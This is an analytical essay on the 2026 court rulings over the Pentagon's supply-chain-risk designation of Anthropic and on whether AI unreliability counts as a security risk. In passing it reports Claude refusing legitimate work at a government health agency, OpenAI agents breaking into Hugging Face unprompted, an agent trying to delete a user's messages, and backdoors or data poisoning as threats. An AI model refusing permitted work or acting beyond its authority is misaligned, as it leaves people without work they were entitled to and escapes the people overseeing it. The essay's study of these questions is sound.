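The Department's justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the Department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". That phrase combines three claims: that nobody can see how Claude works, that Anthropic could manipulate it, and that Anthropic could not be trusted.

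The main manipulation risk in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not contradict, that it cannot alter a model, shut it down or see what users ask it once the Department or its contractor has installed it. The model's weights also stay fixed, so it can't "drift" as new data arrive, which Michael had suggested it could. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Department decides whether to install it.

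By the summer, the government had stopped relying on the risk of a shutdown in mid-operation and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of its model. A vendor has the right to retrain its own model, but the Department feared that Anthropic would use that right against its customer. xAI, by contrast, blamed the changes to Grok's instructions on someone acting without permission.

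Anthropic replied that the Department and outside cloud companies test every new model before using it, with prompts that imitate real tasks. Such tests could miss a backdoor with a secret trigger, since no known method finds every backdoor. But the government gave Lin no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and as far as the court was told, its own audit of the installed software had found no wrongdoing.

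The claim about opacity is true, but it applies to every vendor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and therefore that Claude's technology gave no reason to single out Anthropic. It did not concede that Claude was safe.

The remaining ground was distrust. The complaints in the memorandum were that Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond those in the law, wanted a role in approving operations, taken its case to the press and questioned a use of Claude during active operations. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic had said that the Department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. Lin noted that Anthropic was offering to permit exceptions and had sought no other control over operations. But an officer who needed an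 exception during a battle would have had good reason to worry about having to make that call.

The government's case is strongest when opacity and distrust are combined. Let m be the chance that a vendor tries to slip a harmful change into its product, and d the chance that the customer's tests catch it. Then

chance that a harmful change gets through = m × (1 − d)

Suppose, with invented figures, that m is 2% for a distrusted vendor and 0.2% for a trusted one. If tests catch 90% of harmful changes in ordinary software, the chances of an undetected harmful change are 0.2% and 0.02%. If tests catch only 50% in an AI model, the chances are 1% and 0.1%. Opacity makes both vendors five times as risky, so the difference between them is also five times as large. A customer therefore has more reason to care about trust when buying an AI model than when buying ordinary software.

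If d in the formula is the same for all AI vendors, opacity cannot explain why the government should exclude one and keep another. The difference must come entirely from m, so the government still needed some evidence about m for Anthropic.

### The California ruling

Lin found no such evidence. She ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which she read as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She relied on the text and on a Senate report from 2010, the year Congress passed the measure. The report described a danger from counterfeit parts and malicious code. The defence department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

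The government argued that a company angry enough to criticise the Department in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin thought this did not follow. The record contained months of cordial negotiation, an open refusal of two terms, and one occasion when an Anthropic employee questioned a use of Claude but took no further action. Amodei later told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

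Lin also reasoned that many suppliers of defence software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, so that ability did not distinguish Anthropic. Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. The statute allows exclusion only when it is "necessary" to protect national security, and she concluded that this limit would mean nothing if the secretary could exclude any supplier he found too difficult to trust.

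Much of Lin's order concerns the government's motives and procedure. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive cybersecurity work. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage and concluded that the government's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

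The Department had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who held a different post, had provided it instead. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

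These findings about motive would not help a company that an agency excluded calmly and after proper study. Lin's reading of § 3252 would still help that company, because it does not depend on how the Department behaved. Under that reading, the Department cannot use § 3252 to exclude a company merely because its model is unpredictable.

The best objection to this result came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. If the software refuses a commander's order, the commander is no better off for the vendor having announced its limits beforehand.

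Under Lin's ruling, the Department can still deal with that problem by buying another product. The government answered that this would not keep Claude out of products that contractors build for the military. Lin replied that the memorandum had not raised this concern, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has debarred.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

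On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under § 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. The majority also held that courts should resolve ambiguities in this law in the government's favour because national security is at stake.

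The majority said it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but it held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from doing certain tasks. The majority therefore thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not do national-security work. The majority's phrase closely follows the wording of § 4713.

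According to Steptoe, the majority relied on two episodes. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms ruled out a military operation then under consideration. Lin had discussed what seem to be the same episodes and inferred much less from them. In her account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

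A few refusals at a health agency show that Anthropic's training can block legitimate government work that the customer expected the model to do, but they are weak evidence of how a different version of Claude would behave in combat. The court found them sufficient because it asked only whether the Department's fear was reasonable.

Hegseth used both statutes against the same company on the same day, but their different wording was probably not the only reason the outcomes differed. The majority deferred heavily to the Department, while Lin held that the designation under § 3252 failed even with the greatest deference. The judges also disagreed about what had happened. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and Steptoe explains that it agreed with her that § 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. But the majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim,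 on the ground that the Department had acted because of a disagreement over contract terms. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

### How much did unpredictability matter?

At the hearing in May, unpredictability seemed likely to decide the case. Judge Katsas said that, setting aside the angry rhetoric and the fear of a live "kill switch", the Department would still have one concern, that the "model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports the exchange and points out that opacity is not unique to Claude. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasised trust more and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that both judges suggested unpredictability and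 distrust together could justify the designation.

The ruling gave unpredictability a narrower role. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. In that scenario, the danger comes from constraints the vendor deliberately built into the model, and only the timing of their effect is unpredictable.

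Unpredictability still matters because it can make a narrow restriction wider than anyone intended. A developer that trains a model not to help with mass surveillance of Americans cannot foresee how the model will classify every request, and the model might also refuse a lawful search for foreign spies. The customer would then face limits it had not agreed to.

Anthropic can reasonably reply that the two disputed limits were contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing on the Department's systems. Removing them would have changed what the Department was permitted to do without changing what Claude could do. But Anthropic also trains its models to follow human values and intentions, and that training can itself lead to refusals. The majority's concern applies more to this training than to the contract.

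Both sides were arguing that Claude was not reliable enough. Anthropic wanted to limit how the military used Claude because it feared the model would kill the wrong people. The Department feared that Claude would refuse to act, and saw those limits as the cause.

Steptoe summarises the ruling more broadly, describing Claude's potential "operational unreliability" as the national-security risk and saying that Claude's ability to pose a risk was sufficient, whatever its developer intended. If later courts adopt that description, § 4713 could cover any model that might fail at a critical moment. The passages the press quoted from the opinion are narrower, because they rely on what Anthropic had done and might do to Claude's design.

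### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought that § 4713 requires the same malicious intent as § 3252, and so would have ruled for Anthropic. In a passage that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". (The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition. This is evidently a slip, because on that view she would have had little reason to dissent on the statute.)

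Her emphasis on honesty makes sense for a law about supply chains. A buyer can test for a restriction it knows about, plan around it or choose another product, but it can do none of these things about a hidden function. The majority's approach could also discourage candour, because it used Anthropic's own account of its restrictions as evidence against the company, and a vendor that said less about its training would have given the Department less to cite.

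The best answer to Henderson is that a vendor can honestly warn a buyer only about the restrictions it knows of. If training also produces refusals that nobody foresaw, the buyer cannot plan around them. This answer is more convincing for Claude's training than for the two limits in the contract, which were as clear to the Department as to Anthropic.

### What the rulings mean for other vendors

The following table applies each reading to four hypothetical cases. The judges had to decide only a case like the third, so the other answers are inferences from their reasoning.

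| Situation | § 3252, as Lin reads it | § 4713, as the majority reads it | § 4713, as Henderson reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor secretly plants a backdoor for a hostile state | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A hostile state could easily poison an honest vendor's training data | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A vendor openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
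| A model makes random errors that nobody intended | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The fourth case is uncertain because training always shapes a model's design, so an agency might argue that careless training "manipulates" the design and disrupts the product. But § 4713 covers manipulating a product "so as to" disrupt it, which normally suggests a purpose. Refusals that a vendor trains into a model are intended, unlike errors such as mistaking a school bus for a tank.

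The second case shows that an innocent vendor can be a supply-chain risk under any of the three readings, because someone else may have acted maliciously. Opacity makes such a risk harder to rule out for every large model, since all of them learn from data that outsiders can influence. If the mere possibility of poisoning were enough, an agency could exclude any vendor it chose. Under Lin's approach, the agency would need an articulable reason to suspect the particular product. The D.C. Circuit asks whether the agency's concern is reasonable, which gives the agency more freedom.

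The third case has the widest consequences because other models also refuse requests, not just Claude. When Hugging Face's investigators studied the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safety filters of several commercial models blocked their work. A military team defending a network could have the same problem with many vendors' products. On the majority's reading, an agency could cite such restrictions as a supply-chain risk even if the vendor adopted them to prevent harm.

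A vendor could try to protect itself by accepting the government's terms. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, and Steptoe reads the ruling as confirming that the Department can exclude a supplier that refuses an essential term. But the government told Lin's court that it worried about secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", so a vendor that signed every clause but was known to hold strong views on military AI might still be at risk.

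The majority's reading has limits. Under both statutes, the secretary must find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. An agency that excluded one vendor for refusals but kept a rival whose model refused just as often would struggle to justify its choice. The burden of an exclusion also depends on its scope. ETV Bharat notes that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the federal government as a whole.

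Lin's and Henderson's readings leave a different gap. Suppose an honest vendor's model fails unpredictably in one military task out of 100, and a contractor has built it into a weapon. The model could get people killed, but the Department could not use the supply-chain power against it under either reading. The Department would have to rely on testing, contract terms and ordinary purchasing decisions, which are the usual remedies for an unreliable product and do not require labelling the vendor a security risk.

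### Where the cases stand

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. In June, the Department reconsidered the designation and confirmed it, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026). Anthropic lost in September and asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

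When the D.C. Circuit ruled, Lin's August order was still in force against the § 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. The government had appealed her earlier, temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had decided. Any appeal of the August order would also go to the Ninth Circuit.

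For now, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the Department. The reach of the exclusion is unclear. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the Department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. The firm also thought the Department might be exceeding its powers by suggesting that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems even for work unrelated to a government contract.

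## Does calling unreliability a security risk stretch the term too far?

The main objection to calling unreliability a security risk is that a term covering every kind of failure conveys very little. Hospital staff who are told that their diagnostic model is a security risk should learn something about what might go wrong and whom to call. They learn little if the phrase could equally mean a poisoned model, a stolen password or a tendency to misread X-rays. The judges who disagreed over whether a supply-chain risk requires malice were interpreting statutes, so their rulings don't settle how anyone else should use the term.

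### Concept stretching

Sartori (1970) gave this kind of complaint its standard form in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*. He criticised political scientists who wanted to compare every country using terms developed for Western governments. Many of them made the terms fit by letting their meanings blur, which he called conceptual stretching.

He distinguishes a term's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties those things must have. To make a term cover more cases, a speaker can openly drop one of the properties. "Civil service" makes sense only in a country with a modern state, "administration" fits more societies, and "staff" fits more still. "Staff" has fewer defining properties than "civil service", but its meaning is still precise. Mair (2008) describes dropping properties as lightening a concept so that it can travel farther. A speaker who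 stretches a term applies it to new cases without dropping any properties, and its meaning becomes vague.

Sartori also asks what a term excludes. One school of thought explained politics as the activity of groups but never said what would not count as a group. Its followers could find groups everywhere but learned nothing by finding them. In his view, such terms are useful only as labels or chapter headings.

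Lin and colleagues' definition of AI security requires an adversary who threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. Removing the adversary gives the property-based definition, which is broader but still precise. Removing the three properties as well leaves only "failure". Every large model fails sometimes, so "security risk" would apply to all of them and would not help a buyer choose between them. Yet people who call an erratic model a security threat often want listeners to feel the urgency that an attacker creates. This is stretching in Sartori's sense, because they keep that urgency without the attacker who justified it.

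Vague categories also make statistics misleading. Suppose a regulator counts both attacks and mistakes as AI security incidents. If attacks stay at 100 a year while mistakes rise from 900 to 1,900, the total rises from 1,000 to 2,000. A minister who took "security incident" to mean an attack would think attacks had doubled, and might pay for the wrong defences.

### Securitisation

Some scholars of international relations think the word "security" can also change what governments are allowed to do. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School kept the traditional link between security and survival. But as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they turned from studying threats to studying how people come to see an issue as a threat, a process they called securitisation.

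It begins when somebody with authority claims that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation, and is too urgent for normal procedures. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that people would not otherwise allow. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) quotes the 1998 book's question of when such an argument makes an audience "tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed".

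*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to advanced AI, stresses that a security claim succeeds only if the public or the legislature accepts it. The paper adds that people put up little resistance to claims about abstract threats, because they have no direct experience that could contradict them. That suggests a government would find it harder to frighten people about the chatbots they use every day than about a secret military model.

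*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press, and describes two ways of treating AI as a security matter. Threat-based language names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy. Risk-based language concerns conditions that might lead to harm, and justifies precautions and safety margins. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which people weigh an issue against other goods and compromise.

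They found both kinds of language in official documents. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 10.67% of the codes they assigned were for militarisation and 3.34% for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Across all the texts, "security" accompanied about 13% of the passages they coded for risk and 23% of those they coded for threat. These percentages are calculated from their published counts. So American writers discuss security without an enemy, but the word accompanies threats at nearly twice the rate it accompanies risks. We can't tell from these counts whether any audience accepted exceptional measures as a result.

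A model's unreliability is a risk rather than a threat, because no enemy causes it. Critics of using "security" so broadly fear that the word will lead officials to treat unreliability as a threat.

### What the wide label could cost

If the label "security" covers everything, it no longer helps a team decide what to study first. Suppose a company's security team receives 1,000 reports a month and has time to study 100. Twenty of the 1,000 describe errors that an attacker could exploit. If every report is marked "security" and the team picks at random, it will study two of those 20 on average.

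Even a team with enough time may have the wrong methods. A hospital that treats misread scans as a security problem may assign them to people trained to look for hostile inputs and restrict access. Those skills won't help much if the model misreads one scan in a thousand and nobody is trying to fool it. The hospital needs someone who can collect thousands of representative scans, find out which patients the model works poorly for and decide when a doctor should check its answers.

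Calling unreliability a security risk could also encourage secrecy. Security staff often keep a flaw quiet until they have fixed it, because publicity helps attackers, but a doctor who relies on an AI model needs to know about its mistakes at once. Burton and Lain argue in *Desecuritising cybersecurity* that treating cybersecurity as a matter of national security has already led to the over-classification of threats. Officials who saw AI errors the same way might withhold test results that hospitals and other buyers need.

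Vendors can also exploit the ambiguity. Suppose a company's agent deletes customers' files because the company tested it badly. Under the property-based definition, the company can truthfully announce a "security incident". Many customers will assume a hacker was responsible, and some will forgive the company. If everyone used the attacker-based definition, the company would have to lie to create that impression.

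Finally, a focus on security may draw attention away from harms that don't look like an attack or a breakdown. A recruitment model that always marks women down may be doing serious harm, but it leaks nothing, stays online and gives the same answer every time, so a security team has no obvious reason to examine it.

### The renamed institutes

The best evidence for this last concern comes from Britain. When it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme dangers, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute.

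In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), Kyle wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which others were addressing. The UK Government announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, along with a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

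Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. That is hard to reconcile with what Sunak had promised. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. He found it unclear whether anyone still had a plan to deal with it. Kyle's statement mentioned a "fairness innovation challenge" run by his department, but that is not the same as a permanent team of researchers.

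The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It also pointed out that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. Chinese speakers can presumably still distinguish accidents from attacks, so a shared word need not prevent people from making the distinction, but they need another way to express it when it matters.

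In the United States, the Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Four months earlier, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* had reported reactions to the direction the British and US governments were taking, and warned that a narrow approach might leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, thought overly rigid definitions could backfire because problems do not divide neatly into bias and dangerous content. He also doubted the new names would matter much, since he considered existing policy largely ineffective. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, said some British safety work appeared to be continuing, such as preventing models from generating child sexual abuse material.

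The British case shows that a security remit can leave out bias. But the government changed the name and narrowed the remit at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the word "security" contributed to the omission. The government also used the word narrowly, to refer mainly to crime and national security. The case therefore does not show that widening the term to include unreliable models would draw attention away from bias.

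CAISI's later work suggests why people might want to widen the term "security". The centre no longer had "safety" in its name when it asked for advice in January 2026, but it still covered uncompromised models by treating some of their behaviour as a security risk. A researcher at such a centre who wants to study erratic agents may get approval more easily by calling them a security problem. That is a sensible tactic, but it can stretch the term.

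### Information security has long covered accidents

Defenders of the wide label can answer that the term was already broad before it was applied to AI. Hansen and Nissenbaum trace one of the first uses of "cyber security" to a 1991 American report, *Computers at Risk*. It defined security as protection against the "unwanted disclosure, modification, or destruction of data", and as the safeguarding of the systems themselves. "Unwanted" can include harm that no enemy caused. Hansen and Nissenbaum add that the inherent unpredictability of computers also threatens cyber security.

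This is a good answer to the charge of stretching the term if an agent leaks or destroys data. It is weaker if an agent merely approves refunds inconsistently. Hansen and Nissenbaum also cite two writers from the 1990s who called unpredictability a matter of "cyberspace safety", so even then some specialists preferred a word other than "security".

A more flexible view of concepts would also help those who call unreliability a security risk. Collier and Mahon, in *Conceptual “Stretching” Revisited* (published online in 2013), find Sartori's guidance useful but note that it assumes a traditional view of categories, in which every member shares the defining properties. Some categories instead have a central example, which other members resemble in different ways. If an attack is the central example of a security failure, an accidental deletion resembles it in that records are lost and backups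 are needed. A chatbot giving a wrong date hardly resembles an attack. This view would justify using the term somewhat loosely, but it doesn't establish how loosely.

Even if "security" were kept narrow, it would still overlap with "safety", because other writers have widened "safety" to include deliberate harm. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as part of AI safety.

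The history of information security also partly answers the fear of secrecy. In *Where Computer Security Meets National Security*, Nissenbaum (2005) distinguishes computer scientists' conception of security, which centres on individuals, from that of national-security agencies. Security in the computer scientists' sense often increases openness. The CVE programme publishes software flaws, and European law can require a company to tell customers that it has lost their data. Hansen and Nissenbaum agree that computer security would mostly not count as security in the Copenhagen School's sense.

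But one sense can turn into the other. In 1998, the Copenhagen School dismissed the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an unsuccessful attempt at securitisation, because they had "no cascading effects on other security issues". By 2009, Hansen and Nissenbaum judged that the attempt had succeeded, citing the prominence of cyber security in the US Department of Homeland Security and a new NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia. The same could happen to AI reliability, but the result would vary from place to place. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) argues that the United States, the European Union and China all describe AI as a threat, but that their institutions interpret the threat differently.

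Long usage does not solve the other problems with defining security broadly. A security team that has always been responsible for accidents still has to decide which of its 1,000 reports to read first.

### Attackers exploit accidents

Knowing that attackers use ordinary errors can help the team prioritise the 1,000 reports by how easily attackers could exploit them, but it doesn't justify giving them all the same label. If a quick check for exploitability picked out 60 reports, including 18 of the 20 dangerous ones, the team could study all 60 and have time left for 40 others.

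Sartori would object to keeping the wide label and ranking everything by severity, on the grounds that nobody can measure how much of something there is before deciding what it is. A score that mixed harm to patients with ease of attack would put a frequent but unexploitable misdiagnosis on the same scale as a rare but exploitable leak, and the team couldn't tell from it which kind of expert to send. A company could still use two scores, one for harm and one for exploitability.

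Exploitability also helps match problems to methods, because errors that attackers can use need a security team's skills. But it strengthens the case for secrecy. If someone publishes a list of package names that models keep inventing, programmers can avoid those names, but criminals can also see which ones to register. Lin and colleagues describe a similar conflict over transparency, which helps people find a model's mistakes but may also reveal its weaknesses to an attacker. The argument also doesn't help the hospital whose model misreads scans at random, or the women whom the recruitment model rejects.

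### The cause is often unknown

Security staff may have to act before anyone knows whether there has been an attack. Rescorla says the current best practice for agents, with or without an attacker, is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. He mentions a Meta employee working on safety and alignment whose agent tried to delete all her messages. Anyone in that position should stop the agent first and find out later whether one of the messages contained a planted instruction.

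So security responders are usually the right people to call in the first few hours, whatever the cause turns out to be. If it was a mistake, they can hand the problem to the engineers who train and test the model. During those hours, "possible security incident" is a better label than "security incident", because the cause may still be unknown.

But uncertainty also makes it easier for a vendor to describe a defect as an attack, since nobody outside the company can contradict it for days or weeks. The other arguments for the wide label don't solve this problem either. The most direct remedy is to make the vendor say whether it has evidence that anyone else was involved, and what that evidence is.

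A wide label has one advantage if the same legal duties apply whatever the cause. If companies had to report only attacks, a company that had been hacked would be tempted to call the incident a malfunction. Under a rule that treats both alike, as European privacy law largely does, the company would have to report the incident whichever cause it claimed. It might still prefer to blame a hacker to protect its reputation.

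### Failures without an owner

*For Policy's Sake*, written by a lawyer, argues for separating safety from security but anticipates engineers' objection that rigid categories could reinforce organisational silos. An error can then go uninvestigated because the security staff see no attacker and the product team sees that the software is running. In a small company with one security specialist and nobody responsible for reliability, calling the error a security problem may be the only way to get someone to look at it.

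This is a serious argument for calling unreliability a security risk when nobody else is responsible for reliability, because even someone with the wrong training can restrict the agent's access and ask for help. The argument is much weaker in a large company, which can appoint someone to be responsible for reliability. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI framework already treat reliability or robustness as separate from security and still require or recommend that somebody deal with it.

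The argument also doesn't resolve the concern about bias. A biased recruitment model needs someone responsible for it as much as an erratic agent does, but assigning either problem to the security team doesn't help with the other. How well Britain deals with bias depends on whether the bodies that took over that work have the staff and authority to do it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give another reason to doubt that reliability needs to be called a security issue. They point out that many rules proposed for AI, such as making developers report how they trained a powerful model and how it performed in tests, are normal in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Governments can adopt such rules through ordinary politics. A system for registering, monitoring and controlling every AI model above a certain capability would probably need the stronger justification that security provides. Most of what users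 need for reliability, such as honest test results and quick repairs, falls under the ordinary rules.

### Six cases

The table below applies the two definitions and the test of exploitable error to six cases from earlier sections or close variants of them. It uses the narrow reading of integrity, which covers only the state of the system. A weakness counts as a security problem even if nobody has exploited it yet.

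| Case | Attacker-based definition | Property-based definition | Exploitable error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A museum's chatbot gives the wrong date for an exhibition | No | No | No, unless an outsider could profit from it |
| A coding assistant keeps inventing the same package name | Yes, as a vulnerability | Yes, because a malicious package could steal or alter data | Yes, if an outsider can register the name |
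| An attacker poisons a model's training data | Yes | Yes if he alters stored data, but doubtful if he only posts text that the developer collects | No, because he plants the behaviour himself |
| An agent deletes customers' records by mistake | No | Yes | Only if an outsider could foresee or provoke it, and would gain |
| An agent breaks into another company without being told to | Only if an attacker need not be a person | Yes | Only if an outsider could foresee or provoke it, and would gain |
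| A vendor openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks | No | No, unless the model also refuses tasks the customer was promised | Only if an outsider could trigger a refusal and gain from it |

The two definitions differ most clearly on the accidental deletion, and also on the break-in if only a person can be an attacker. They can differ in the opposite direction on poisoning through public web pages.

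Calling the wrong exhibition date a security problem makes no useful difference, because somebody just needs to correct it. For the invented package, the label affects who works on the problem and what they try to achieve. A reliability engineer would try to reduce the model's overall error rate. A security specialist would start with the package names that recur, and could register them or block their installation while the model was still producing them. Treating poisoned data as a security problem means the developer should expect an opponent who may try again by another route, so removing the bad documents is not enough.

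The company has to restore the records after the accidental deletion under either definition. The label affects whether its staff also look for an intruder and how they count the incident in their statistics. In the Hugging Face break-in, the label mattered mainly at OpenAI, where on-call staff let suspicious activity continue once they traced it to a test.

The label can make the most difference in the case of the vendor's refusal, even though the facts stay the same. If the refusal is labelled a contractual matter, the buyer can negotiate or choose another product, but if it is labelled a security risk, a government may be able to exclude the vendor, as the D.C. Circuit allowed. The test of exploitable error would treat most disclosed refusals as contractual matters, but not all. For example, an intruder might plant text about nerve agents in a company's logs so that its AI tools refused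 to analyse them. The company's security team would then have to deal with the refusal, even if the vendor had disclosed it.
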